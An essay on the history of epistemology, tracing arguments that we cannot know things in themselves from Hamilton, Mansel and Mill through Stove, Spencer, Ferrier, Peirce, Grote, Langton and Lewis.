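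Mansel then explained that he took Hamilton to mean, by existing "objectively", existing as an object of perception, and so in relation to a perceiver. On this interpretation, when Hamilton said that we know shape as it is in bodies, he was speaking of bodies as they appear to us in space. Hamilton "does not attempt to decide" whether the real body has that shape apart from us. There are then three things to consider: the mind, the material phenomenon it perceives, and an unknown thing in itself behind the phenomenon.

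In later editions Mill conceded that if every attribute we perceive is a joint product of the mind and the object, as a salt is of an acid and an alkali, then we know none of them as they are in the object, and the substantial doctrine of relativity is true. He denied that this was Hamilton's view. Hamilton said that we are conscious of primary qualities as belonging to something other than ourselves, with nothing of ourselves mixed in, and thought that philosophy could separate the mind's share in an act of knowledge from the object's. Mill thought it absurd to ask how much of a salt is due to the acid and how much to the alkali. Chemists can answer by weight, but only because they can obtain the acid and the alkali separately, and we cannot obtain an unperceived object to compare with a perceived one.

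Mill also corrected a piece of Mansel's evidence, the claim that Hamilton sided with Descartes rather than Locke on the primary qualities. Locke had said that these qualities are in bodies whether or not we perceive them. Descartes had said more cautiously that our ideas represent the qualities as they are, or at least as they may be. Mill reread the passage and found that Hamilton was criticising both men. Hamilton thought that philosophers who believe we perceive only our own ideas have no right to say more than Descartes did, but he did not count himself among them. Mansel withdrew the claim in 1867.

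Most of the passages favour Mill. Hamilton wrote of two things in perception, the mind and the external object, and Mill could find no sign of a third. Alexander Campbell Fraser, who had succeeded Hamilton in his chair and defended him against Mill, agreed with Mill on this point. Mansel's interpretation would also have deprived Hamilton of what he most wanted from natural realism. If the extended body we perceive is only a phenomenon, and the real body is an unknown cause behind it, then matter is unknown and problematical after all. Ryan (1979), in *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy*, thought that a sophisticated follower of Kant could have ignored Mill's attack, but found it quite implausible that Hamilton was one.

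Mansel did have some passages on his side. Hamilton wrote in his notes on Reid that qualities "exist only as they exist in relation to our faculties", which is a claim about what exists and not a truism. Mill quoted it to show that Hamilton called qualities relative to us, but did not explain how it could mean only that we know what we can know. In another note Hamilton said that all knowledge has a subjective and an objective element. Mill had a better answer to this passage, because Hamilton explained elsewhere that a sensation always accompanies our perception of shape without being part of it.

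Mansel thought it significant that Hamilton's critics disagreed. Mill had used the passage about the book and the number twelve to argue that Hamilton secretly believed we know things in themselves, while Stirling had used it to argue that he secretly believed we know only representations. Mansel suggested that Hamilton "has only to stand aside and let them run against each other". But opposite criticisms may both be right if a philosopher has said incompatible things. According to Ryan, Stirling found the contradiction so plain that he thought Hamilton must have noticed it, and accused him of being disingenuous. Mill saw only confusion, and the passages give us no reason to suspect anything worse.

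Even so, Mill overstated his case when he called Hamilton's doctrine a barren truism. He took the claims about modes and about faculties to mean only that we know as much of a thing as we are capable of knowing. That is a fair reading of the claim about faculties, but Hamilton also said that even with a separate sense for every mode of existence, we would remain ignorant of the substance that has the qualities, and many philosophers would deny that. Hamilton could give up the view that we know only effects, admit that we know an orange's shape as it really is, and still hold that we know nothing of the substance that has the shape.

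Mansel noted in a footnote that, strictly, Hamilton thought we immediately perceive primary qualities only in our own bodies, as extended organs of sense, and infer them in everything else. Mill reported that Hamilton even said in his lectures that ten people looking at the sun see ten different objects, because different rays reach each of them. Mansel thought that this made no difference to the argument. But on Hamilton's view, we know an orange's roundness by inference. If inference can tell us about a shape that the orange has independently of us, then being at a distance from a thing and learning about it through its effects does not by itself prevent us from knowing what it is like.

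### The worst argument in the world

After his third edition, Mill came across an unfinished passage in the continuation of Hamilton's dissertations. In it, Hamilton began with the self-evident point that all knowledge consists in a relation between the thing known and the knower. He went on to say that we therefore know qualities only as relations, and that "we know nothing in itself". Mill thought this confirmed his view that the doctrine was a truism, but only Hamilton's starting point is a truism, not the conclusion he drew from it.

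In 1985, the Australian philosopher David Stove held a competition to find the worst argument in the world. *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World* (Franklin, 2002) reports that Stove gave half the marks for how bad an argument was and half for how widely philosophers had endorsed it. He awarded himself the prize for an argument that Alan Olding caricatured as "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see": we can know things only as they are related to us, or only under our forms of perception, or only so far as they fall under our conceptual schemes, so we cannot know things as they are in themselves.

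Stove was chiefly concerned with idealists, and he called the version he found in Berkeley "the Gem". Berkeley invited anyone who believed in unperceived trees to try to think of one. Whoever tries has the tree in mind, so Berkeley concluded that nobody can conceive of a tree existing outside all minds. On Stove's analysis, the premise is only that we cannot have trees in mind without having them in mind. That someone is thinking of a tree is a fact about the thinker, and it need not be part of what they think about the tree. A geologist can think about a forest that grew before there were any animals. She thinks of it as a forest that nobody saw, and her thinking about it does not mean that someone saw it.

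Stove applied the argument to food to show that its form was at fault. In his version, we can eat oysters only if they meet the physiological and chemical conditions for being eaten, so we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves. He also made fun of the phrase "as they are in themselves", since "things as they are", or simply "things", would often do as well.

Franklin reports that Alan Musgrave noticed another sign of the argument, the use of hyphens, in a passage by Arthur Fine. Fine argued that we interact with whatever we observe, so our information is always about "interacted-with-things". He concluded that the realist has no direct access to the world. The hyphens make an interacted-with-thing sound like a special kind of object, which we know instead of the ordinary kind. But a bridge is the same bridge after somebody photographs it, and we do not need a separate word for photographed-bridges.

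### Why the conclusion does not follow

We can write the argument out more exactly. Let K(s, Fx) mean that a person s knows that a thing x has the property F. Let R(s, x) mean that x stands to s in whatever relation knowledge requires, such as being within reach of the person's senses. Call a property *independent*, written I(F), if a thing can have it whether or not any knower is related to the thing. The argument is then:

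- **Premise.** For every s, x and F, if K(s, Fx), then R(s, x).
- **Conclusion.** For every s, x and F, if I(F), then not K(s, Fx).

An argument is invalid if its premise could be true and its conclusion false. Suppose that only one person and one orange exist. She is looking at the orange and knows that it is round, and it would be round even if she were not there. The premise is true, because the one thing she knows about is in front of her, but the conclusion is false, because she knows a property the orange has independently of her. The example shows only that the premise does not rule out such knowledge, not that anybody really has it.

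The argument can still seem valid because "we cannot know a thing out of relation to us" has two meanings. It may mean that nobody ever knows a thing while standing in no relation to it. This follows, because it only restates the premise, and it is one of Mill's truisms. Or it may mean that nobody can know what a thing is like apart from its relation to us. This is the conclusion Hamilton needs, but it does not follow from the first meaning. Similarly, nobody can photograph a dark room without letting in some light, but a photograph taken with a flash shows where the chairs stood in the dark.

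Franklin gives the example of a calculator that shows 4 when someone enters 2 + 2. We can explain this by the wiring, but we also have to mention that 2 + 2 is 4, because an engineer designed the wiring to follow the laws of arithmetic. Franklin was answering sociologists of science such as David Bloor, who thought that if causes explain a scientist's belief, good reasons do not. The same answer works against Hamilton's claim about modification, because a result may reach us only through a mechanism with a nature of its own and still be correct. But we can check a calculator's answer by counting on our fingers, while we have no second way of perceiving the world against which to check all our senses at once.

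### What would make it valid

A defender of Hamilton may reply that nobody means the argument to stand on the bare premise, and that he was relying on something he thought too obvious to state. Any one of the following assumptions would close the gap:

- Whatever we learn by way of a relation is only that relation.
- Our faculties alter everything they take in, and we cannot correct for the alteration.
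- To know a thing in itself is to know what has its qualities, apart from the qualities.
- We know what a thing is like only if we can compare it with our perception of it.

The claim that we know only the modes our faculties are fitted to receive supplies none of these, because it is just a form of the original premise.

#### Learning by way of a relation

In the unfinished passage, Hamilton seems to have assumed that whatever we learn through relations must itself be a relation. Yet we constantly learn other things this way. If a bank clerk counts the coins in a bag and tells the owner there are forty, the owner learns this only through the clerk's fingers and voice and his own ears, but being forty in number is not a relation between the coins and the clerk. Hamilton himself classed number as a primary quality.

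Mill's account of knowing would support the assumption if it were right. If knowing a property is only being impressed by it in some way, we may seem to know only impressions. But this confuses what produces our knowledge with what the knowledge is about. A friend's letter affects its reader through marks on paper, but he learns from it that she has moved to Leeds. Mill could answer that "forty coins" means only the sensations we would have if we counted them. That is a theory about what our words for properties mean, and it needs a separate argument, because it does not follow from the fact that knowledge requires a relation.

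#### Alteration that we cannot correct

Hamilton's claim about modification amounts to only part of the assumption about alteration. The assumption requires the alteration to affect every quality, but in his edition of Reid, Hamilton exempted the primary ones. It also requires the alteration to be impossible to correct, but he made it the main task of philosophy to separate the mind's contribution from the object's. Mill compared this to the way astronomers correct the observed positions of stars for the bending of light in the atmosphere.

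Mansel's interpretation meets the requirement better, though his two examples do not quite agree. An acid loses its sourness in a neutral salt, and someone who knew only the salt would have no idea that the acid was sour. But iron is still iron in a horseshoe, as Mansel said. A man who has handled only horseshoes knows that iron is heavy and that it rusts, and both were true of the metal before the smith shaped it. To keep all knowledge relative, Mansel would have to show that a thing's own qualities are always lost in perception, as the acid's sourness is lost in the salt.

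Mansel also tried to explain how Hamilton could tell the two shares apart without knowing things in themselves. Some elements are present in every perception and others change from one to the next, so he thought we could assign the constant ones to the mind and the changing ones to the object. But an element may be constant because all objects have it. Everything we see is extended, which we would expect whether the mind spreads its objects out in space or bodies really are extended. In the example of the two books and two readers, any amount common to all the totals could likewise belong to the books or to the readers.

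#### What has the qualities

The claim about modes does give Hamilton a valid argument. If we know only qualities, and the thing in itself is what remains when we take all the qualities away, then we do not know the thing in itself. But "in itself" now means apart from any qualities, whereas at first it meant apart from any relation to a knower. An orange might be round without anyone to perceive it, and we might know that it is. We would then know something about the orange as it is apart from us, but we still would not know it "in itself" in the new sense, because that sense excludes all qualities, including roundness.

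This argument is therefore sound only as a claim about bare substance, and it has no bearing on whether oranges are really round. Hamilton's students would have had trouble noticing the change, because in a single sentence of the lecture he defined the absolute both as what exists "in and for itself" and as what exists without relation to our faculties.

A modern philosopher might instead propose that every property we detect is a power to affect us or other things, and that a thing must also have properties that are not powers. This view avoids the idea of a substance without qualities. Hamilton came close to it when he said that we know matter only in its effects, but he could not have held it consistently, because he thought we know extension as more than the cause of an effect.

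#### Comparing a thing with our perception of it

Mansel stated the remaining assumption outright. He wrote that we believe the object exists out of relation to us, but cannot say how far it resembles what we apprehend, because "we have no means of comparing the two together". This is the most serious argument for Hamilton's conclusion, because it identifies a comparison we would need to make and cannot, rather than inferring that our knowledge is inadequate simply because it is ours.

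If we cannot compare an orange with our perception of it, we have no grounds for saying that the two differ, so Hamilton cannot conclude that the orange's shape is only relative to us. The argument also proves more than he wanted, because if we need a comparison to know what the orange is like, we presumably need one to know that it exists apart from our perception. Hamilton said that we know it exists by a primary belief, which we ought to trust. But we believe just as naturally that the orange is round, and he would have to explain why we should trust the first belief and not the second.

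### The question that remains

Stove's diagnosis does not apply to every argument that we cannot know things in themselves. Franklin, who defends the diagnosis, exempts Kant's central arguments. Stove found a few small examples of the bad argument in Kant, but Kant argues first from the antinomies, from what must be true for experience to be possible, and from the role of construction in geometry and counting. Hamilton's law of the conditioned deserves the same exemption. He based it on the difficulty of conceiving either a bounded or an infinite space, so his argument, whether or not it succeeds, does not rest merely on the fact that our conceptions are our own.

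Franklin also exempts the sceptics. Someone who suspects that a demon produces all our experiences can point out that these experiences would be exactly the same whether or not the demon existed, so they favour neither hypothesis. Franklin calls this an argument from symmetry. It adds the premise that two incompatible explanations fit all the evidence equally well. To answer it, we have to show either that they do not or that we have other grounds for choosing between them.

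Franklin treats some other targets with less of this care than they deserve. He reduces Bloor's case to the claim that we cannot know things as they are because social and causal processes produce our theories. But Bloor also argued that any set of observations is compatible with several theories. Franklin has a good answer, which is that observations can support one theory better than another without ruling the other out. If so, Bloor underestimated what evidence can do, which is a different mistake from the one Stove described.

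Franklin disagrees with Stove about what should replace the bad argument. He grants that there is a real problem about how we get beyond our own perspective to see the world as it is. Stove denied this, because he thought that we are in direct contact with the world, much as a thermostat is, and that the confusion starts when we take phrases like "in the mind" literally. Franklin objects that our perceptual experience depends on what goes on inside our heads, and that calling its relation to outside things "direct" does not help. Mill had made nearly the same objection to Hamilton's footnote.

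A second way of getting beyond our own perspective, which Descartes took, relies on God. Franklin gives a modern version from Richard Taylor. A passenger on a train sees stones on a hillside that spell out a welcome to Wales. If he thinks they rolled there by chance, he cannot also treat them as evidence that he has reached Wales. Taylor argued that, likewise, we can trust our senses as a source of information only if somebody designed them to provide it. But we can learn a tree's age from its rings, although nobody arranged them as a message, because a tree normally adds one each year. A natural process can carry information if its results depend on the facts. This does not fully answer Taylor's argument, since we learned about tree rings through our senses.

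The third way is to argue that real objects are the best explanation of our experience, as atoms are the best explanation of the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. An orange rolls in any direction, fits a cupped hand and casts a round shadow whichever way we turn it. Its being round would explain all three, which gives us some reason to believe that it is round whether or not we are there. Berkeley could reply that God gives us sensations that fit together this way. Franklin prefers to explain them by physical objects, but he admits that nobody understands this kind of inference well enough to say exactly why Berkeley's explanation is worse.

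## Whether an unknowable substance can be asserted at all

When we infer a round orange from the way it rolls, casts a shadow and fits the hand, we infer something with a known feature. Hamilton's substance has no known features, yet he said that it exists, that it is distinct from the qualities, and that it explains why they always occur together. To assert these things is to claim to know them. If "unknowable" means that we can know no truth about a thing, he contradicted himself with each statement, and again when he called the substance unknowable, since that would also be a truth about it.

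Hamilton would answer that we know that the substance exists but not what it is. This removes the obvious contradiction, since we can know that someone has rung the doorbell without knowing who it is. But we could learn the caller's face and name by opening the door. We still need to ask what there is to learn about a substance, and what entitles us to say that one exists.

Hamilton asserted the existence of mind, matter, space, time and God, and denied only that we can comprehend them, according to a *Book Review* of W. J. Mander's *The Unknowable* (2020), a history of Victorian metaphysics. Mander describes opposition from empiricists such as Mill, who restricted reality to what the senses could reveal, and from idealists, who held that reason could know what lies beyond the senses.

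### Jacobi's objection to Kant

The German philosopher Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi (1743–1819) had raised the difficulty against Kant in 1787. Kant held that we receive sensations because something affects us, and Jacobi asked what that something is. It can't be the orange as it appears to us, because on Kant's account our minds make that orange partly out of those sensations. If it is the orange in itself, then Kant has called a thing in itself a cause, although he held that the notion of cause can give us knowledge only of phenomena.

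The Kant scholar Sebastian Gardner recalls Jacobi's complaint that he had to begin the *Critique of Pure Reason* again year after year, because he needed the thing in itself to get into Kant's system but could not stay there with it. Many readers credit the point about causes to G. E. Schulze, who published it under the name Aenesidemus, or know it from Schopenhauer. The German lecture notes *Kant Vorlesung (8)* trace it to Jacobi, five years before Schulze.

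Kant could reply that thinking is different from knowing, so we can think of something as the ground of our sensations without knowing anything definite about it. This shows that the thought of a ground makes sense, but we can also think that our sensations have no ground, so we still need a reason to prefer one thought to the other. Kant also thought it absurd to suppose an appearance with nothing that appears. But if an orange appears to us, it follows only that there is an orange, not that the orange has an aspect that never appears.

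Hamilton was in a weaker position than Kant. He wanted substance to be the cause that connects a thing's qualities, but in his own theory a cause is an earlier form of the same thing. The substance of an orange is supposed to exist at the same time as its colour and taste and to support them. It is therefore not an earlier form of them, and Hamilton's theory of causes gives no reason to believe in it.

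### Spencer's Unknowable

Herbert Spencer (1820–1903) thought he could supply the missing reason. The opening part of his *First Principles* (1862) is called "The Unknowable", and in the prospectus reprinted in the book he promised to carry the doctrine of Hamilton and Mansel "a step further". Hamilton had called our notion of the absolute a mere negation, but had also said that we find ourselves "inspired with a belief in the existence of something unconditioned". Spencer saw that a mere negation would give us nothing to believe in, and concluded that we have a positive though indefinite consciousness of the absolute.

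Spencer argued for this partly from the meaning of "relative". The word makes sense only in contrast to "non-relative", so a person who says that all our knowledge is relative is already thinking of something that is not. He also argued by subtraction. When we think of any ordinary thing, we think of something under certain conditions and limits. If we remove these in thought, we remove only them, so we must still have some consciousness of what they limited. We cannot say what qualities it has or how much of it there is, but he thought we are no less certainly conscious of it.

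The argument from contrast establishes very little. We understand "mortal" by contrast with "immortal", but this does not show that anyone lives for ever. The argument from subtraction is more interesting, and we can try it on an orange. If we stop thinking of the orange as yellow, then as round, then as being in any place, we are left with the thought of "something", which would apply equally well to a lemon or a toothache. We have made the thought more general, but we haven't found an ingredient that was in it from the start.

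Spencer also argued that we cannot get rid of the belief in a reality behind appearances, and that no belief can have a better warrant than its persistence. But a belief may persist through what Hamilton called negative necessity, which is no evidence that the belief is true. Hume's followers would also deny that everyone has the belief Spencer describes.

Spencer also gave the Unknowable some content. In his prospectus, he describes the laws of science as principles found throughout all "manifestations of the Absolute". If tides and fires are its manifestations, we know a great deal about what it does. According to the *Book Review*, Mander objects that Spencer makes many claims about a thing he declares unknowable. Spencer could answer that the claims concern only its effects and that its nature remains hidden. That answer is consistent, but it makes the Unknowable a cause we know by its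 effects, as a physician knows an undiscovered germ. We would need another argument to show that we could never learn what it is like from any of its effects.

### What we can be ignorant of

James Frederick Ferrier (1808–1864), a friend of Hamilton, denied that we are even ignorant of the thing in itself. In his *Institutes of Metaphysic* (1854), he placed a theory of ignorance between a theory of knowledge and a theory of what exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Frederick Ferrier* quotes the central law of his theory of ignorance: "We can only be ignorant of what can possibly be known".

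Ferrier took ignorance to be the lack of some knowledge that a mind could have. A person without a watch may be ignorant of the time, and human beings may be ignorant of many things that only a greater mind could know. But nobody is ignorant that two and two make five, because there is no such fact to know. On this definition, we can be ignorant of the hidden sides of Hamilton's polygon, since a being with more senses could learn about them. We can be ignorant of Hamilton's substance only if some possible mind could know what it is.

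Ferrier argued that no mind could know matter by itself. He started from the premise that a mind that knows anything must also have some awareness of itself. He inferred that we only ever know an object together with a subject, and that matter by itself is a contradiction, which even God could not know. On his view, we are therefore neither acquainted with it nor ignorant of it. He concluded that whatever exists must be some mind in union with its objects.

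John Grote, in *Exploratio Philosophica* (1865), agreed with Ferrier's starting point but noted that Spencer and many others rejected it. Even if we accept that starting point, Ferrier's next step has the same flaw as the argument Stove called the Gem, since a person's awareness of herself does not make her part of what she knows about an orange. But Ferrier's law of ignorance does not depend on this step, and it may still count against a substance without qualities if there is nothing about such a substance for any mind to know.

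#### Peirce and the meaning of "incognizable"

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) doubted that we can mean anything by an unknowable thing. In *Questions Concerning Certain Faculties Claimed for Man* (1868), he asked whether a sign can have a meaning if by definition it stands for something "absolutely incognizable", or impossible to know. He argued that we form all our conceptions by abstracting from what we find in experience and combining the results. Nothing incognizable occurs in experience, so we have no conception of it, and a word that conveys no conception has no meaning.

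Peirce denied that we can form the conception by putting "not" in front of "cognizable", as an opponent may suggest. He argued that "not" is not a concept by itself and that whatever we can conceive is something of the kind we can know, so "not cognizable" is a contradiction of the form "A, not-A". He also considered the statement that all ruminants are cloven-hoofed, which covers animals that nobody will ever examine, and answered that induction can make it probable but never certain. He thought that there is always more we could know than we do know, but that the idea of something beyond all possible knowledge contradicts itself.

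We can use ordinary conceptions to describe a truth that nobody could know. Suppose that the number of oranges that ripened in Sicily in 1700 was even, and that nobody ever finds this out. Then it is true that the number was even and that nobody ever knows it was. To know this whole truth, a person would have to know that the number was even. But if she knew that, the second half would be false. So nobody could know the whole truth, although we understand every word of it.

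*The Reach of Ignorance* (2019) distinguishes ignorance due to how the world happens to be from ignorance due to the conceptual structure of the case. We do not know the number of oranges because nobody happened to count them, whereas it is logically impossible for anyone to know the combined truth. Ferrier and Peirce therefore went too far if they meant that every truth is knowable by some mind. Peirce was less confident than his argument suggests. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities*, he repeated the denial with three others and said that they "cannot be regarded as certain".

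The example does not help Hamilton much. We can construct an unknowable truth only because we start with an ordinary fact, that the number was even. Hamilton would need a corresponding unknown fact about the substance of an orange, but he said that we cannot conceive of any.

### Mill's possibilities of sensation

Mill's simpler objection was that we have no evidence of an inmost nature behind all the impressions a thing could make. He also tried to explain why people believe in it anyway. In the *Examination*, he analysed matter as "permanent possibilities of sensation". To believe that there is an orange in a shut drawer is to believe that we would have certain sensations if we opened it. Mill believed that Calcutta existed although he was not perceiving it, because he believed he would still have sensations of it if he were suddenly transported there.

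Mill noted that these possibilities come in groups, and that they last while our actual sensations come and go. Other people can rely on the same ones. Changes in one group also regularly follow changes in another, whether or not we are having any of the sensations, as when a fire burns down in an empty room. So we begin to treat the possibilities as lasting things that cause our sensations. We also notice that each experience depends on something other than itself, and we come to suppose that experience as a whole does too. In Mill's view, this is how we arrive at the idea of a substance behind everything we could experience.

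Explaining how people came to hold a belief does not show that it is false. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005) points out that we might still infer an external cause from how stable and well connected the possibilities are. Mill refused to draw this inference because it would take us beyond all possible experience. He said he assumed only that we have a tendency to extend the laws of experience that far, "not the legitimacy of the tendency". His reason is close to Jacobi's objection. We have learned about causes from things within experience, and need some further reason to apply that knowledge beyond it.

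Mill's restriction is compatible with bacteriology. A germ is also a group of possible sensations, including those we would have at a microscope, so he could accept its existence on the usual evidence. The restriction excludes only causes that no observer of any kind could detect.

The possibilities themselves raise a more serious problem. Most people would say that a person who opened the drawer would see something yellow because there is an orange in it. Mill can say the same, but on his view he is only repeating that the person would have those sensations. And before there were any animals to have sensations, the earth would have consisted of possibilities with nothing actual behind them. H. F. O'Hanlon, one of the critics Mill listed in his third edition, claimed in the title of his reply that the doctrine, "if logically carried out", is "Pure Nihilism".

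This is too harsh, since Mill never doubted that there are actual sensations. He could also answer that explanations must stop somewhere, and that a substance we know nothing about would explain the sensations no better than the possibilities do. He is right about Hamilton's substance, but an orange's real shape would explain why sight and touch agree. So the objection gives us some reason to believe in bodies with qualities of their own, but no reason to believe in a further thing without qualities.

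Mill also struggled to explain the mind without a substance. He tried to treat the mind as a series of feelings, with a background of possible ones, but admitted that he could not explain how a series could be aware of its own past. Ryan calls this analysis "confessedly abortive". Grote thought that Mill was inconsistent about what a thing is even in the *Logic*. In one place a thing seemed to be an unknowable substratum with knowable attributes, and in another just the attributes existing together.

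### Knowing a thing and knowing about it

John Grote (1813–1866), professor of moral philosophy at Cambridge, thought the idea of a thing in itself came from confusing two ways of speaking about knowledge. We say we know a person or a town, meaning we are acquainted with them. We also say we know facts about them. German uses *kennen* for acquaintance and *wissen* for knowledge of facts, and French has *connaître* and *savoir*. Grote had no objection to describing knowledge in either way, as long as we do not switch from one to the other in the middle of an argument.

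We can become better acquainted with an orange by handling it, cutting it open and tasting it. Our acquaintance may never be complete, but however far we take it, we are getting to know the orange itself. Now suppose that we learn every fact about the orange, including that it is round and that it is sweet. The orange is the subject of all these judgements, not a further fact that we have yet to learn.

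Grote thought Hamilton's claim about modes mixes two senses of knowledge, knowing facts about a thing and being acquainted with it, and he called using both at once "almost a sort of juggling". Hamilton in effect tells us that after we have learned all of a thing's modes, "you know all about it, but you do not know it". If knowledge means knowing facts, the modes taken together are everything there is to know, and our knowledge may be partial but is not relative. If it means acquaintance, "absolute" just means "complete".

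Hamilton might defend himself with cases in which someone knows facts about a thing without being acquainted with it. A person might study maps and histories of Venice for years and still learn something on first arriving there. But she would learn how the light falls on the water and how the canals smell, and Hamilton would count these as further modes. Being acquainted with a place therefore doesn't bring anyone nearer to a substance without qualities.

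Grote assumed something that his argument does not establish. He said that the thing, as an object of knowledge, "is all that can be known about it". This excludes a bare subject left over when we have listed every quality, but not a quality of the orange that we have no means of discovering, since that quality would also belong on the full list.

### The dilemma for a bare substratum

Suppose that the substance of an orange, as Hamilton conceives it, has a nature of its own. We could in principle ascribe that nature to the substance, so it is one more quality. But Hamilton's substance is what remains when we set all the qualities aside, so we have to set this one aside too and consider whatever has it. If that also has a nature, we must repeat the step, and we never reach the substance.

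If instead the substance has no nature, then there is no truth about it that we fail to know. As Grote put it, we have no means of distinguishing an "unqualitied" thing, and there is nothing to know about it. He compared talk of knowing it to talk of eating light or smelling sound. He also noticed that followers of Kant wavered between calling the attempt to know things in themselves absurd and calling it presumptuous. If the attempt is absurd because there is nothing to know, we are not being modest when we give it up.

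Hamilton could say that the substance does have a nature, which is simply to support qualities, but then we would know its nature. If its nature includes anything more, the first difficulty returns. Berkeley would add that we have not yet explained what "support" means.

Some philosophers have argued for a bare substratum for another reason, which gives Hamilton a better defence. Two oranges could be exactly alike in every quality and still be two, so it seems that something other than their qualities must make each one the orange it is. If this reasoning is right, we have grounds for believing in a substratum, but it does not follow that we are ignorant of anything. We can point to the orange on the left and the one on the right and talk about each. If their substrata differ only in being two, then once we know that there are two, there is no further difference between them for us to miss.

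The dilemma therefore undermines the conclusion Hamilton drew from his claim about modes, though it does not prove that no substance exists. If a quality is anything we could know about an orange, then we do know the orange only through its qualities. But Hamilton also thought that even ten thousand senses would leave us ignorant of existence in itself. If those senses revealed all the orange's qualities, and nothing further were true of it, there would be nothing about it left for us to know.

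### Knowing that and knowing which

A modern defender can give up the bare substratum and still hold that things have hidden qualities, each with a definite nature. We may know that an orange has some such quality without knowing which one. *The Reach of Ignorance* argues more generally that we can admit ignorance of some things without endorsing scepticism, because our knowledge that there are things we do not know is as secure as any we have.

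The difference depends on where we put the word "know". Let Fx mean that a thing x has the quality F, and let G(F) mean that F is the ground of x's powers, whatever gives x the power to look yellow, to roll and so on. Using K for "we know that", we can write the two claims as follows:

- **Knowing that:** K(for some F, Fx and G(F)).
- **Knowing which:** for some F, K(Fx and G(F)).

A person may know that some ticket in a raffle will win without knowing of any particular ticket that it will win. Similarly, we can know that a quality is present without knowing which quality it is. On this reading, knowing which quality it is requires knowing it by its own nature, so describing it as "whatever gives the orange its powers" is not enough.

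In the raffle, the ticket holder's ignorance ends with the draw. For a case of permanent ignorance, suppose that either of two qualities, A and B, would give an orange exactly the same powers. With either, it would look yellow, roll, tip a balance and redden litmus paper in the same way. If we know that one of them is present, we cannot find out which by experiment. David Lewis later argued that we are ignorant in this way, treating a property's causes and effects as a role that different properties could fill.

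This version avoids the dilemma because A and B have natures, so there is something for us not to know, and we can accept that the nature of each is a quality. Spencer's indefinite consciousness also has a role in this version, as the general thought that the orange has some quality or other, which need not be a faint awareness of A or B in particular.

Mill would still ask what evidence we have that powers need any further quality to ground them, and Peirce would ask what we mean by a difference between A and B that could never affect any experience. The answers cannot come from Hamilton's definition of substance, since A and B are qualities and he counted qualities among the modes. If one of his ten thousand senses disclosed A itself, we would know what had been hidden. To claim that we would remain ignorant even with all those senses, a defender has to show that every sense responds only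 to what a thing does, and that A and B do exactly the same things.

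## Why knowing what things do might not tell us what they are

Hamilton argued that because we know things only through their relation to us, we know only that relation. Two claims about properties can support a similar conclusion without repeating his mistake. The first is that all we detect in a thing is what it does, and the second is that different underlying qualities could do exactly the same things. Rae Langton found an argument in Kant that relies on the first, and David Lewis constructed one that relies on the second.

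A chapter of Robichaud's *What Lies Beneath?* (2011), co-written with Langton, sets out the pattern these arguments share. The most fundamental properties we can discover by experience are relational, but the most fundamental properties that exist are intrinsic. So experience cannot tell us what the most fundamental properties are. The premise about experience implies that we are missing something only if intrinsic properties also exist, since relational properties might be all there are.

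A property is intrinsic if a thing has it independently of everything else. The thing could have it while alone in the universe, and any exact duplicate would have it too. It is less clear whether powers, such as fragility, are intrinsic. A glass alone in the universe would still break if something struck it, which suggests that its fragility is intrinsic. But if the laws of nature were different, an exact duplicate of the glass might bounce instead. Langton therefore counts a property as intrinsic only if a thing could have it with no other things and no laws, which rules out fragility.

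On Langton's reading, Kant did not count an orange's shape as fully intrinsic, though it seems to be, because it depends on how the orange's parts are related to one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Langton calls such properties "comparatively intrinsic" and does not claim that we are ignorant of them. Her claim about our ignorance covers only properties that consist in neither powers nor the arrangement of parts.

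### Langton's reading of Kant

In *Kantian Humility* (1998), Langton proposed that when Kant denied that we know things in themselves, he meant that we do not know their intrinsic properties. Many Kant scholars dispute this interpretation, but other philosophers have taken up the argument for its own sake. It runs as follows:

1. Substances have intrinsic properties. They also have powers to affect other things.
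2. These powers do not reduce to the intrinsic properties.
3. We can know a thing only so far as it affects us.
4. Things affect us through their powers, not through their intrinsic properties.
5. So we do not know the intrinsic properties of things.

The claim that we must be affected is a form of Hamilton's premise, but Langton adds a claim about what affects us. Kant thought it "completely unreasonable and stupid" to complain about the resulting ignorance, because the complaint amounts to wishing to know things without senses.

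Langton argues that powers do not reduce to intrinsic properties because the laws of nature might have been different. Under other laws, a thing with the same intrinsic properties would have had different powers, so its intrinsic properties alone do not determine what it can do.

James Van Cleve objected that our ignorance does not follow from this alone. Smoke does not reduce to fire, and under other laws fires might burn without smoke, but under the laws we have, we can learn of a fire from its smoke. If a certain intrinsic property always goes with a certain power, perhaps we can likewise learn of the property from the power. Langton could answer that we learned the connection between smoke and fire by observing both, whereas nobody has observed an intrinsic property apart from its effects. This is a good answer, but it adds a premise about how we discover which things go together.

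In an early work, Kant argued for a stronger premise, that substances never act on one another through their intrinsic properties. His reason was that God could create a substance with all its intrinsic properties but no power over anything else, and would have to add something to make it act. If so, intrinsic properties never affect us. But an intrinsic property may still contribute to an effect even if it needs the help of a law, just as the chemicals in a match head help it light even though it also needs oxygen.

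Allais, in *Intrinsic natures* (2006), also rejects the division between inert intrinsic properties and causal powers, both as an interpretation of Kant and as an account of the world. Allais prefers to read Kant as contrasting knowledge of a thing by its effects on other things with knowledge of it as it is apart from them. To know a thing's powers is to know it by its effects. This reading does not need inert properties, but it leaves open whether powers are all we know. Locke would say that we learn an orange's shape from its effects, and so know something about the orange as it is apart from them.

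Frank Jackson thought an argument from how things affect us was incomplete, because we might come to know fundamental properties through the powers they give things, unless different fundamental properties could give things the same powers. Lewis tried to show that they could.

### Lewis's final theory

David Lewis (1941–2001) was an American philosopher who taught at Princeton. His paper "Ramseyan Humility" appeared in 2009, but philosophers had already read it in manuscript, and some replies were written before it was published. Lewis agreed with Langton's Kant that we are ignorant of the intrinsic properties of things, though he left open whether Kant had meant this. He also stressed that the things themselves are not hidden. The orange with the unknown properties is the same orange we see and eat.

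He asked his readers to suppose that physicists have finished their work and have a true theory, T, that names every fundamental property that plays an active part in what happens. The fundamental properties are the smallest set of properties needed to describe the world completely. Mass and charge might be among them, but being red or being metallic would not, because more basic properties account for these.

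T contains two kinds of words. Theoretical terms, or T-terms, are words that the theory introduces to name fundamental properties. O-terms are the rest of our language, the words we understood before we had the theory. The "O" stands for "old", not "observational". Lewis assumed that the old language can express every possible observation, and that it names a fundamental property only as the occupant of a role, in phrases such as "whatever makes these two things attract each other".

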